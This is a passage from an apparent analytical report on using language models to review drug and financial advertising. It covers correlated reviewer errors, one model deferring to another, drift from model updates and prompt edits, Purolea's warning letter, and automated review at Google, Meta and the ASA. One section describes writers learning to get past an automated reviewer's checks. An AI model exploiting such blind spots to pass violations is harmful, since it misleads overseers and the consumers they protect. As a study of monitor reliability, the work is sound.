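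In most pairs, the two models' misses will be partly correlated. If each model misses a share p of violations, and r is the correlation between their misses, both miss a share p² + r·p(1 − p). With p at 10 percent and r at 0.5, both miss 5.5 percent of violations. The second model then catches 45 percent of the violations that the first one missed, compared with 90 percent if their misses were uncorrelated.

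Language models share many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 of them on multiple-choice legal questions. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more of the same errors when they shared characteristics or were more accurate. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though the two models have no publicly known connection. A second model may therefore repeat the first one's errors even if it is more accurate or comes from another company.

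These studies mostly measure whether two wrong models choose the same wrong answer. When the only verdicts are pass and violation, two wrong models always agree, so the relevant measure is how often both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) includes a useful measure of this, the chance that both models are wrong given that at least one is. For two reviewers that each miss 10 percent of violations, this chance would be about 5 percent if their misses were independent and 100 percent if they were identical. A firm with a reference set could calculate it for any pair of reviewers.

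The legal test is also more encouraging for promotional review than its majority vote suggests. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. That doesn't help someone who needs a single answer and can't tell which model is right, but a firm can send a promotion to a person whenever any model flags it. A violation then gets through only if every model misses it. False flags add up across models, as they do across rules, so two or three models would be more practical than 15.

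Giving the models different tasks may reduce the overlap in their errors more than using models from different companies would. Fox and colleagues' fact-by-fact check, for instance, caught different kinds of error from their ordinary reviewers. Supplying the source text should also help, because some shared errors come from misconceptions the models have in common, and supplying it corrected most failures in Epstein's test.

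A model can also defer to another model. Lijo had one model check another's one-page briefs against company filings, with a prompt that stated how often the drafter made errors and what checking and mistakes would cost. When the prompt understated the drafter's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than it did with the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none. The experiment used a single model with explicit costs, so results may differ in other set-ups. But the risk is easy to avoid by not telling the second model that the first has passed the promotion, or how reliable the first is.

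### When a model also wrote the promotion

Marketing teams increasingly draft with language models, so the same model, or one from the same family, may write a promotion and then review it. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes evidence that models rate their own text above text by people or other models. The preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own output. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of panels of model judges, cites work that found judges also favour text from models in their own family, even when they score it against a rubric, as a compliance reviewer does.

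Part of a model's preference for its own text may reflect better text rather than bias, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. To remove quality and style from the comparison, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models judge sets of story requirements that each model had selected from a common list, instead of finished prose. When the models didn't know who had made a selection, they no longer preferred their own. Labels attributing a selection to the judge itself raised the selection's score, and labels attributing it to another model lowered it, whether or not the label was true. A firm should therefore remove any note of who or what wrote a draft before a model reviews it.

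That won't remove preferences based on style, which real advertisements have and the story requirements did not. These experiments also measured quality ratings, and a model could rate its own draft highly and still flag a rule violation in it. None of them tested whether a model passes more violations in advertising it wrote.

Shared blind spots are probably the greater danger, because they don't depend on any preference. Suppose a model drafts the Ostrivane page and leaves out methotrexate because it treats the combination as a dosing detail. If the same model reviews the page with the same label, it is likely to do so again. A model from another family might do better, but an expert's list of critical facts that includes the combination would make both models check for it.

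## Why do approval standards drift?

Testing an automated reviewer shows a firm how well it works at the time of the test. A few months later, the reviewer may give the same promotion a different verdict, even though nobody at the firm decided to change the standard. This is called drift in standards, and the term also covers a reviewer's failure to follow a change in the rules.

Approval standards drift for at least five reasons. The vendor can change the model, staff can edit its instructions, and the system can reuse its own past approvals as examples. Human reviewers can also shift their criteria, and writers can learn which wording passes. Some of these changes make approval easier and others make it harder, so they can partly cancel out and go unnoticed.

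### Ordinary variation between runs

A language model sometimes gives different verdicts when asked the same question about the same text. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three models on 500 questions drawn from US appeals court cases in which the judges had disagreed. Each model answered every question 20 times, with its randomness setting at the minimum. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers to 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o to 43 percent and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4 percent. A legal expert who compared some of the conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in them, only differences in how they weighed the arguments.

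*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two small OpenAI models repeatedly choose the better of two answers. On average, 13.6 percent of runs differed from the model's usual choice, but the models made the same choice every time on about a third of the questions and chose each answer almost equally often on a few. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) found that small models could give identical outputs on repeated runs of finance tasks, while larger ones were less consistent. Both studies used models that are now old and cases chosen to be close.

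A firm can run the same model twice on the same promotions to estimate how much the verdicts vary by chance. A later change in verdicts suggests drift if it is clearly larger than this variation or mostly goes in one direction.

### The vendor changes the model

A firm that rents a model from a vendor doesn't control when the model changes. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) that GPT-4 correctly identified numbers as prime or composite 84 percent of the time in March 2023 and 51 percent in June.

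More recent studies have tested models as judges. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had successive models review papers submitted to a machine learning conference, using the same instructions each time. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended accepting 62 percent of 183 randomly chosen papers, and Opus 5.5, released about seven months later, recommended accepting 10 percent. Opus 5.5 did not recommend 95 of the papers that Opus 4.6 had recommended, and it added none. Human reviewers gave favourable ratings in about 24 percent of all reviews for the conference, so the older model was more lenient than the human reviewers and the newer one was stricter.

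Guo also told both models that the conference accepts about 30 percent of papers. The gap between them was still 79 points on a smaller sample, so stating the standard in the prompt did not make the models apply it equally. Part of the gap arose because the newer model noticed more weaknesses, listing a median of 27 per paper compared with the older model's 12. A third model judged most of the weaknesses on both lists to be supported by the paper. If a firm stops any promotion with more than a set number of findings, its standard would tighten in the same way if a new model read more closely.

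Newer models are sometimes more lenient, however. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All five version changes he examined shifted the grades, two towards leniency and three towards severity. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found a different failure when they tested models on research proposals. A new version of Mistral Small gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score but still wrote specific reasons for each one, so a person who read only the reasons would have thought the model was working.

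| Version change | Material | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5 | Conference papers | Favourable reviews fell from 62% to 10% | Guo |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Conference papers | Favourable reviews fell from 68% to 15% | Guo |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | Essays | 45 points more lenient | Sunkavalli |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | Essays | 133 points stricter | Sunkavalli |
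| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | Essays | 125 points more lenient | Sunkavalli |
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Research proposals | More lenient by about a third of a standard deviation | Zhang and Yang |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | Research proposals | 93% of proposals got one score | Zhang and Yang |

A firm can often delay an update by staying on a fixed version, but only while the vendor offers it. Claude Sonnet 4 stopped accepting requests partway through Sunkavalli's study, after its provider classed it as a legacy model.

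These studies probably overstate the risk for promotional review, because they used overall quality scores, and even a small shift can move a score across a threshold. Answers to a question such as "does this page state the fee?" have less room to shift. Content moderation, in which models apply written rules to social media posts, is a closer comparison. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that recent models from different companies mostly made the same decisions, but that their differences were systematic. Google's Gemma 4 labelled some posts as intolerance or threats that Gemini 3.5 labelled as merely rude or, in a few cases, safe. In promotional review, a new model seems most likely to change the judgements that resemble quality scores, such as whether risks are prominent enough or what the net impression is.

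### Staff edit the instructions

Staff change the prompt and the requirement library for good reasons, such as clarifying a rule or reducing false flags. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) measured how such edits can affect a model's judgments. Models judged records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe under a written policy. The researchers reworded the policy, and three people confirmed that each new version kept the original meaning.

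Moving the exceptions from the middle of the rules to a section at the front had the largest effect. In three of the four small models, it changed 6 to 9 percent of verdicts, on top of the variation between identical runs. Advertising rules contain many exceptions, and an editor might well collect them in one place to tidy the document. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such effect, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

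When an edit actually made the policy more lenient, for instance by replacing "any violation" with "clear and significant violations", the five models changed between 32 and 71 percent of their verdicts. All but one of the 516 changes were from unsafe to safe. This is the correct result if the editor meant to relax the policy, but an editor who adds "clear" after complaints about a few false flags may not expect it to affect every promotion the firm reviews.

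Edits to a policy can change verdicts even when the rules stay the same. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and committee notes to the policy, between 2.5 and 10.5 percent of verdicts changed, mostly to unsafe, although some of that could be ordinary variation. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), researchers swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". On one set of test questions, the swap raised the share of violations that the small model Gemma 2 missed from 6 to 46 percent, and lowered the share of acceptable items it wrongly flagged from 26 to 4 percent.

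Borderline cases are the most sensitive to wording. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) asked models what an automated checker could verify, then repeated each question in neutral rewordings. Claude Opus contradicted its own answer in 33 percent of borderline cases and 5 percent of clear ones. A firm that tests a new prompt only on a few obvious violations could therefore miss a change in how the model judges borderline ads.

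### Past approvals become examples

Many systems look up similar past cases and show them to the model along with the new draft. This helps the firm treat like cases alike, but it also means a mistaken approval can influence later ones. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) varied the recorded outcomes of past cases separately from their facts and found that the two had opposite effects. Models leaned towards the recorded outcome, but the facts of the past cases created a contrast, making the new case look worse beside a strong case and better beside a weak one.

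These effects partly offset each other when the earlier approval was correct, but they would add up when it was a mistake. Suppose the firm has wrongly approved an Ostrivane page promising "relief from week two", and the system retrieves it when a milder version arrives. The model would see that the earlier page was approved, and the new draft would look careful in comparison. This is an inference, because the experiment did not use promotions, but it suggests that mistaken approvals influence later reviews more than sound ones do. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that an earlier score alone can also sway a model, even when the researchers chose the score at random.

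One wrong approval can lead to others, and the total depends on how many each one causes. If each leads to *m* more on average, the first leads to *m*, those lead to *m*², and so on. When *m* is less than 1, the total, including the first, is 1/(1 − *m*), which is two when *m* is 0.5 and ten when *m* is 0.9. When *m* is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until someone intervenes.

Nobody appears to have measured *m* for promotional review, but the process is well documented in AI agents that store their past work. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) added errors to a driving agent's stored examples. The agent's performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks, even though it could not add examples of its own.

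Removing the original mistake may not stop a system from repeating it, because the system may have already turned it into a general rule. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes this from the case where a system retrieves an old error and reuses it. If a system summarised its past approvals as "early-relief claims are acceptable in patient material", deleting the first Ostrivane page would leave that rule in place.

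Paraphrasing also contributes to drift. The founder of a messaging company writes in pharmaphorum that a language model rewording an approved claim can overstate a benefit with a single adjective, or turn a limited comparison into an absolute one. If the firm approves the new wording and bases the next draft on it, each change can be small enough to pass review while the claim moves further from the evidence.

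### Human reviewers change their criteria

People's standards also change. Sunkavalli notes that education researchers have long known that examiners become stricter or more lenient over time. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues found something similar among people who evaluate language models. The evaluators needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out their criteria partly by grading, which the researchers called criteria drift. Some of this drift is learning. A reviewer who has seen 200 fund advertisements may recognise a problem that she had no rule for at the start, but she will have judged the first 50 by a different standard from the last 50.

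How often reviewers see violations can also shift their criteria. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), Levari and colleagues showed people a long series of dots, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each one was blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. They did this even when the researchers warned them about it or paid them to be consistent. Likewise, when threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they began to reject proposals they had earlier considered ethical.

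An automated pre-screen leaves fewer violations for reviewers to find, so they might start objecting to wording they used to accept. But most of the feedback they get is about false flags, which could make them more lenient instead. It is not known which effect is stronger in promotional review.

A change in human reviewers' standards can spread to the software, because their decisions determine what goes into the requirement library, which phrases the tool learns to ignore and which verdicts the firm treats as correct in its tests. If the reviewers have become stricter, an unchanged model will appear to have become more lenient in those tests.

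### Writers learn what passes

Any fixed test loses some of its value when the same people face it repeatedly. Marketing staff reuse wording that passed and drop wording that failed. Much of this is good for the firm, because writers learn the rules as they learn to state risks properly. But they also learn, without meaning to, to repeat omissions the reviewer misses, because a draft that passes with such an omission looks to them just like a good one.

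A reviewer's catch rate can fall even if the reviewer never changes, because writers learn what it flags. Suppose it catches 90 of every 100 violations. Writers then learn to avoid 60 of those 90 but keep making the 10 it misses. The reviewer now catches 30 of 40, or 75 percent. The firm publishes no more violations than before, but the reviewer would still catch 90 percent of violations in a test on last year's promotions. A manager who saw flags fall by two-thirds might also conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

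Zhang and Yang looked for this kind of effect by revising research proposals over six rounds in response to one model's judgements. They detected no moderate or large gain specific to that model. However, no memory carried over between rounds, whereas marketing staff remember for years what was approved.

### How 98 percent agreement can hide a shift

Firms often check a model update by running the old and new versions on the same promotions and counting how often they agree. Suppose a firm has 200 reference promotions, and experts have agreed that 40 break the rules and 160 comply. The old version catches 36 of the 40 violations and wrongly flags 4 compliant promotions. After an update, 4 verdicts change, all from a flag to a pass, so the two versions agree on 98 percent of the promotions.

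That figure doesn't show which promotions changed, and the table gives the two extremes.

| | Before the update | After, if the 4 are violations | After, if the 4 were false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations missed, of 40 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Compliant promotions flagged, of 160 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Correct verdicts, of 200 | 192 (96%) | 188 (94%) | 196 (98%) |
| Agreement with the old version | – | 98% | 98% |

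If the 4 were false flags, the new version no longer raises them and misses only the same 4 violations as before. If the 4 are violations, it misses twice as many as the old version. In the second case, a firm that reviews 10,000 promotions a year, with violations in a tenth of them, would go from about 100 false passes to about 200. Overall accuracy falls only from 96 to 94 percent, because most of the set is compliant promotions that both versions pass.

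The four changes could still be due to chance, since Epstein's repeated run changed 8 of 284 results, a slightly higher rate. Their direction is more suspicious than their number, because all four turned flags into passes. The old version passed 160 of the 200 promotions, so changes spread at random would mostly have turned passes into flags. The probability that all four would fall on the 40 flagged promotions is about 1 in 700. But random changes tend to affect borderline cases, and if those were equally likely to change in either direction, the probability would be 1 in 16. The firm would need to read the four promotions, and ideally test more violations, before deciding what had happened.

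Small shifts can also accumulate. Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026, so a firm that adopted each one would have gone through four updates. If each new version passed four more violations that the previous one had caught, the last version would miss 20 of the 40, even though each version's verdicts matched the previous version's on 98 percent of the set. The firm would detect the decline by comparing each version's verdicts with the experts' and counting missed violations separately.

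Other summary statistics have the same weakness. The 12 models in Sunkavalli's study had similar correlations with the human grades, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average grades differed by as much as 219 points out of 1,000. Correlation measures whether a model ranks essays in the same order as people do, and a model can do that and still pass far more essays than they do.

### When the rules move and the reviewer doesn't

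A firm could avoid much of this drift by freezing the model, the prompt and the library, but the reviewer would then keep applying the old standard after the regulator adopted a new one.

The clearest recent example of this drift is an untitled letter that FDA sent in March 2026 about a consumer video for an injectable diabetes drug. FDA objected that the video's claim that the drug had "the most FDA-approved uses" in its class misleadingly implied that the drug was superior. According to Sidley, FDA had taken the opposite view in a 2005 warning letter about an advertisement for the allergy drug Zyrtec. That letter criticised other parts of the advertisement but accepted the line "No other antihistamine is approved to treat more allergies than Zyrtec", because it truthfully described approved uses.

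Sidley presents this as a contradiction of decades-old precedent, but the precedent it cites is a single letter, and the two advertisements differed. FDA also objected to the 2026 video's comic tone and to its costumes, which were bright orange for the character representing the advertised drug and dull grey for the one representing its competitors. The agency may have thought that a factual claim became misleading in that setting. Sidley considers that view unsupported. It mentions FDA research on an invented drug, in which comparing approved uses in video advertisements made people think the drug worked better, but doing so in print did not. The firm fairly treats this as weak evidence, although the March letter did concern a video. Even so, a company relying on the Zyrtec letter would have had good reason to think the claim was safe.

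An automated reviewer built on older letters would probably pass "the most FDA-approved uses", and might cite the Zyrtec letter as its reason. Because the letter is real, the citation would be especially persuasive to a human reviewer. The automated reviewer would also have few examples of FDA objecting to the colour of a shirt. It might do better with other recent objections, such as those to images of patients playing golf or sharing a meal, because FDA has long objected to unsupported claims about quality of life. ProPharma's *Decoding FDA's Recent Advertising Enforcement Actions* (2025) notes this history, though roughly a quarter of the letters it reviewed from September 2025 also raised the charge. Life Science Leader's *Beyond The Fine Print* argues that scrutiny of overall impression is growing in the 2026 letters as well.

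The new letters may be hard to add to the system because their format has changed. ProPharma found that FDA's earlier letters had a background section with the drug's risks and full approved use, followed by objections under separate headings. The September 2025 letters began with the advertisement, and the untitled letters among them cited no statute or regulation. Software that sorts letters by heading and legal citation could find nothing to extract from the new ones and leave them out, so the library would appear up to date but still reflect the older standard. If the software did include them, the model would have conflicting letters on comparisons of approved uses, and its verdict could depend on which one it retrieved.

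Watching for changes in the regulation would not help either, because FDA now applies the ban on false or misleading advertising differently even though its wording is the same. An untitled letter does not bind other companies, so a firm may reasonably decide to keep making a claim like the one in the March video. With a frozen reviewer, the firm would keep making the claim without ever considering whether it should.

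The written rules may soon change too. Television drug advertisements must state the main risks, but under the "adequate provision" standard they can leave out the longer "brief summary" of risks if they tell viewers where to find the full label, such as on a website or by telephone. In September 2025, the government announced that it would end this arrangement, according to Covington's *FDA and HHS Announce New Measures to Curb Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertising* (2025). FDA then put a proposed rule on its regulatory agenda, with publication expected in December 2026. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Eliminate Adequate Provision Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising* expects a comment period of 60 to 90 days after that, so the change could hardly take effect before 2027. FDA does not always keep to its timetable, according to RAPS's *Experts ending adequate provision would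 shut down prescription drug ads*, so the change could come later.

The rule would require the brief summary in the broadcast itself. Levy and Wasserstein (2026), in *Coming Soon*, think this could make advertisements so long and expensive that it would amount to a ban. Once the rule took effect, a reviewer that still accepted a web address in place of the summary would pass almost every television advertisement that broke it. But a reviewer that had learned of the change from news reports and applied it today would flag advertisements that are still legal. The library therefore needs each rule's effective date as well as its text.

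In its April 2026 budget request, FDA also asked Congress to treat a drug as misbranded, and therefore illegal to sell, if a consumer advertisement creates "a misleading impression" of the drug's approved uses or effectiveness, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. This change would bring the statute closer to the approach FDA already takes in its letters.

Repeating the test on the reference set would not reveal that a reviewer's standards were outdated, because the agreed verdicts would be outdated too. Suppose the set includes an advertisement with a "most approved uses" claim, which the experts who assembled the set in 2024 marked as compliant. The test would score a reviewer as correct for still approving the advertisement and as wrong for rejecting it in light of the March letter.

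## What has happened where automated review is already in use?

There appears to be no public case of an automated reviewer at a drug company or broker-dealer approving a misleading promotion. Such cases may have gone unreported, since companies have little reason to announce them and a regulator that objects to an advertisement usually can't tell whether a person or a model approved it. The evidence from daily use comes from related work, such as advertising checks on online platforms, and from one small drug manufacturer in Michigan.

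### Purolea Cosmetics Lab

Purolea made homeopathic products, including treatments for shingles and genital herpes. FDA inspected its plant in October 2025 and sent the firm a warning letter on 2 April 2026 (*Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2026). The firm had told investigators that it used AI agents to help comply with FDA's rules. It had used AI to create its product specifications, procedures and the master records that control production.

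The investigators found that Purolea had sold its products without process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably yields products that meet their specifications. The firm replied that it hadn't known of this requirement because the AI agent never told it.

In this case the AI was an author and adviser. It didn't review advertising and had no power to approve anything. Many of the firm's problems also had little to do with AI. Investigators saw insects, filth and leaves inside the plant. The firm released products without testing them for microbes, accepted suppliers' test results without checking that they were reliable, and did not review batch records before release. FDA also said the shingles and herpes products were unapproved new drugs. Given this carelessness, the firm would probably have broken the rules wherever it got its advice.

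The only evidence of what the AI agent left out is the explanation from the firm, which shifted some of the blame away from itself. The FDA's letter doesn't include the firm's questions or the agent's answers, so the agent may have mentioned validation in a document that nobody read.

The firm's quality unit was responsible for approving or rejecting such documents, so it could have overruled the AI at any time. Kalie Richardson, a lawyer interviewed in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026), thinks nobody at the firm knew enough about manufacturing rules to see that the AI was wrong. She thinks FDA objects to using AI drafts without reviewing them, not to drafting with AI.

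A similar mistake could happen in promotional review if a firm asked a model to write its requirement library. If the model left out a rule, the automated reviewer would check every draft against the incomplete library and pass those that broke the missing rule. A human reviewer who relied on the same library would be no more likely to notice.

In a letter, FDA told Purolea that if it resumes production with AI's help, an authorised person in the quality unit must review and clear whatever the AI produces. That instruction is based on manufacturing rules, which give the quality unit a defined role. FDA's advertising rules don't name anyone inside the company who must approve a promotion, so the letter doesn't establish the same duty for advertising.

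The letter is the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) explains that the earlier ones concerned whether an AI product was itself a medical device. The law firm also warns companies that they remain responsible for what their AI produces.

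### Advertising checks on Google and Meta

Online platforms check far more advertisements than their staff could read. Google says it blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion advertisements in 2025 and suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts. Digital Today reports that the company used its Gemini model in this work and stopped more than 99 percent of violating advertisements before users saw them. If that share applies to the 8.3 billion, up to 83 million reached users before Google stopped them.

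The 99 percent figure probably leaves out the violations that matter most for judging the system, which are those Google never detected. Unless Google estimates these separately, a misleading advertisement that went undetected all year would not lower the figure. Google also enforces its own policies, which differ from drug and securities law, so an advertisement for Ostrivane that omitted methotrexate might not count as a violation.

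Much more is known about Meta, because Reuters obtained internal documents written between 2021 and 2025. Gulf Times also ran the November 2025 Reuters investigation, under the title *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*. According to the documents, Meta showed users an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day. This figure can't be compared with Google's yearly total, because it presumably includes repeat showings of the same advertisement.

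Before advertisers bid for space, Meta's software estimates the probability that each advertiser is committing fraud. Meta banned an advertiser only if the estimate was at least 95 percent. A likely scammer below that threshold could keep advertising but had to pay more to win an auction, which Meta called a penalty bid. Meta intended the higher price to deter scammers, and it also made up some of the revenue Meta lost by showing fewer of their advertisements.

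Meta's 95 percent threshold for banning advertisers protects honest ones. Suppose Meta accurately estimates a 90 percent probability of fraud for each of 1,000 advertisers. Then 900 are fraudsters and 100 are honest, and Meta bans none of them. If the only options were to ban an advertiser or leave it alone, this threshold would suit a company that considered one wrongful ban as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters in business (0.95 / 0.05). The people who lose money to the fraudsters would probably choose a lower threshold.

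Meta's warning systems had flagged much of the fraud, so better detection would have helped only if it raised the fraudulent advertisers' scores above the threshold. Meta's other rules were lenient too. It blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, and some of the biggest spenders received more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts.

In the first half of 2025, according to one document, the team that vetted suspect advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its revenue, or about $135 million. Scam advertisements with higher legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months, according to another document, so the team could have given up only about 4 percent of that income. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the 0.15 percent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard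 limit.

Police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there, and Meta's staff found that only 23 percent violated its policies. The others, which included promotions for fake concert tickets, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", according to an internal presentation. A language model that checks ads against an incomplete requirement library would likewise miss violations of the requirements left out.

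The documents are good evidence of how Meta's rules worked, because Meta's own staff wrote them for internal use. The reporting later won a Pulitzer Prize (The Pulitzer Prizes, *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). The documents' estimates of scale are weaker evidence. In one document, Meta's staff projected that about 10 percent of the company's 2024 revenue would come from scams and banned goods. Stone called that figure "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but he declined to give a corrected one.

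Stone also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months. There may have been fewer scams, or people may have stopped reporting them. In 2023, Meta's staff estimated that users were submitting about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of these. Those reports weren't about advertisements, but users who get no response when they report a message may not bother to report an advertisement.

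### Language models replace Meta's human reviewers

The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that language models had taken over about half of the post and advertisement review requests that Meta previously sent to people. The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story. Meta planned to replace more than 90 percent of human review for some formats by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

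People still usually handle appeals, which can correct false flags but not false passes.

Five months later, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had been a "mess". They described teams cut to half or two-thirds of their former size and AI systems that removed acceptable posts, particularly in languages other than English, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people when it acted against violating content, and found 10 percent more violations.

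Both accounts could be right, since a system can improve on average and get worse in some languages. Meta's percentages are also hard to interpret without the share of violations that human reviewers found. If they found 50 of every 100 violations, an AI that found 10 percent more would find 55 and miss 45. If they found 80, it would find 88 and miss 12. The dispute concerns content moderation in general, and neither side gave separate results for advertisements.

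### Meta's product risk reviews

Meta has also automated reviews of its own products. Like a drug maker checking its advertising, the company decides whether its own work may go ahead. Before launching a feature, it checks for risks such as harm to minors or to users' privacy. People used to do almost all of the reviews, and a feature could not reach billions of users until they approved it. In May 2025, the American broadcaster NPR reported that Meta would soon automate up to 90 percent of these reviews (Allyn and Bond, 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*). NPR had obtained internal documents and spoken to current and former employees.

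Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision", which identifies the risks and what the team must do about them. Before launch, the team itself verifies that it has met those requirements. People may still review a project if it involves new risks or the team wants more advice, but the team decides whether to request this review.

This arrangement has two weaknesses that could also affect promotional review. The system depends on the team's answers, so it may miss a risk the team overlooked. The team also has a reason not to request a human review, because Meta judges it partly on how quickly it launches products. A marketing team that could choose whether a lawyer saw its draft would have a similar incentive. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that some earlier self-assessments had become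 box-checking exercises that missed significant risks.

Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing decisions that no person had assessed. However, Meta's internal documents showed that it was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Oversight of products in the European Union would stay with Meta's Irish headquarters. Citing an earlier report by The Information, EMARKETER adds that privacy teams might lose their authority to delay launches.

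In October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation. Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for product, credited automation with "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes" in an internal memo, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). At that point, AI reviewed low-risk updates, while people audited them later and still reviewed high or novel risks.

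Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, describes a programme that handles tens of thousands of reviews a year, with manual processes as "the fallback — not the default". He writes that AI usually does a first pass and experts double-check it. He doesn't say whether the experts check before launch, which would make the AI a pre-screen, or afterwards, which would mean the AI had already approved the product.

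Protti also reports that reviews are now faster and more accurate, but he gives no error rates or audit results. No public account appears to trace a particular harm to an automated review. Staff warned NPR about the change, but outsiders still have no data to test their prediction.

### Selecting cases and approving them

Regulators mostly use AI to choose which advertisements their staff should examine. These advertisements are already public, so if the system misses a violation, the advertisement stays public, as it would have without the system. An automated approver that misses a violation, by contrast, approves a misleading advertisement for publication.

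The software itself could be identical. What matters is what happens to an advertisement when the system finds nothing wrong.

| System | What it decides | If it finds no problem | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's advertising review | Whether an advertisement breaks Meta's rules | The advertisement can run | Human reviewers, usually on appeal |
| Meta's product risk review | Which risks and requirements apply | The product team can launch | People, if the team asks for a review or a later audit finds an error |
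| The ASA's monitoring system | Which advertisements experts should examine | The advertisement stays public | ASA experts, who decide whether to act |

False flags also do less harm when software only selects advertisements for human review. An ASA expert can discard a false flag after reading the advertisement, before the advertiser hears about it. When a platform wrongly rejects an honest advertisement, the advertiser has to notice and appeal.

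A system that selects material for experts to review still influences the result, because experts spend their time on what it shows them. If they come to rely on it and stop looking elsewhere, its misses will matter more.

### The ASA's monitoring system

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) has published more about its system than the other regulators have about theirs. The software collects advertisements from social media, search engines and websites, and AI models pick out those that concern a particular topic or may break a rule. Each week, the ASA's experts receive a list of these advertisements with explanations of the possible problems. They decide whether to contact the advertiser or ask a platform to take the advertisement down.

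The ASA's Active Ad Monitoring system scanned 28 million advertisements in 2024, ten times as many as in 2023. In 2025 it processed more than 60 million and supported over 30 projects on subjects such as gambling and prescription weight-loss drugs, according to the ASA's *Active Ad Monitoring system*. The Media Leader's *ASA’s AI monitoring system processed twice as many ads last year* reports that 68 of the formal rulings the ASA published that year, or 23 percent, originated with the system.

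The article also credits the system with the 22,383 advertisements that advertisers amended or removed in 2025. The ASA's *Annual Report 2025* attributes that total to the organisation's work as a whole, which included handling complaints about 25,397 advertisements. The number amended or removed because of the system alone is therefore unknown, and probably much smaller.

After ruling in 2023 against misleading airline claims such as "sustainable" and "eco-friendly", the ASA checked about 140,000 airline advertisements and found five that were clearly non-compliant. Experts didn't read all 140,000, so the automated filter may have missed some violations. Clear violations were still almost certainly rare, because the filter would have had to miss more than 99 percent of them for even 1 percent of the advertisements to be in breach.

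The finding is less informative about how airlines word their environmental claims. Many of the 140,000 ads may have made no environmental claims, and the ASA does not say how many did. The word "clearly" also excludes borderline cases, and the filter may have missed ads that mislead by omission.

Complaints from the public also help the ASA find what its software misses. If the experts uphold a complaint about an advertisement that the software scanned but didn't flag, the ASA has found a false pass. It doesn't appear to have published how often this happens. RPC's *ASA & CAP 2025 Annual Report* notes that the share of the ASA's regulatory resources spent on proactive work rose from 5 percent in 2012 to 45 percent by the end of 2025, while the share spent on responding to complaints fell from 67 to 38 percent.

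### FDA and FINRA

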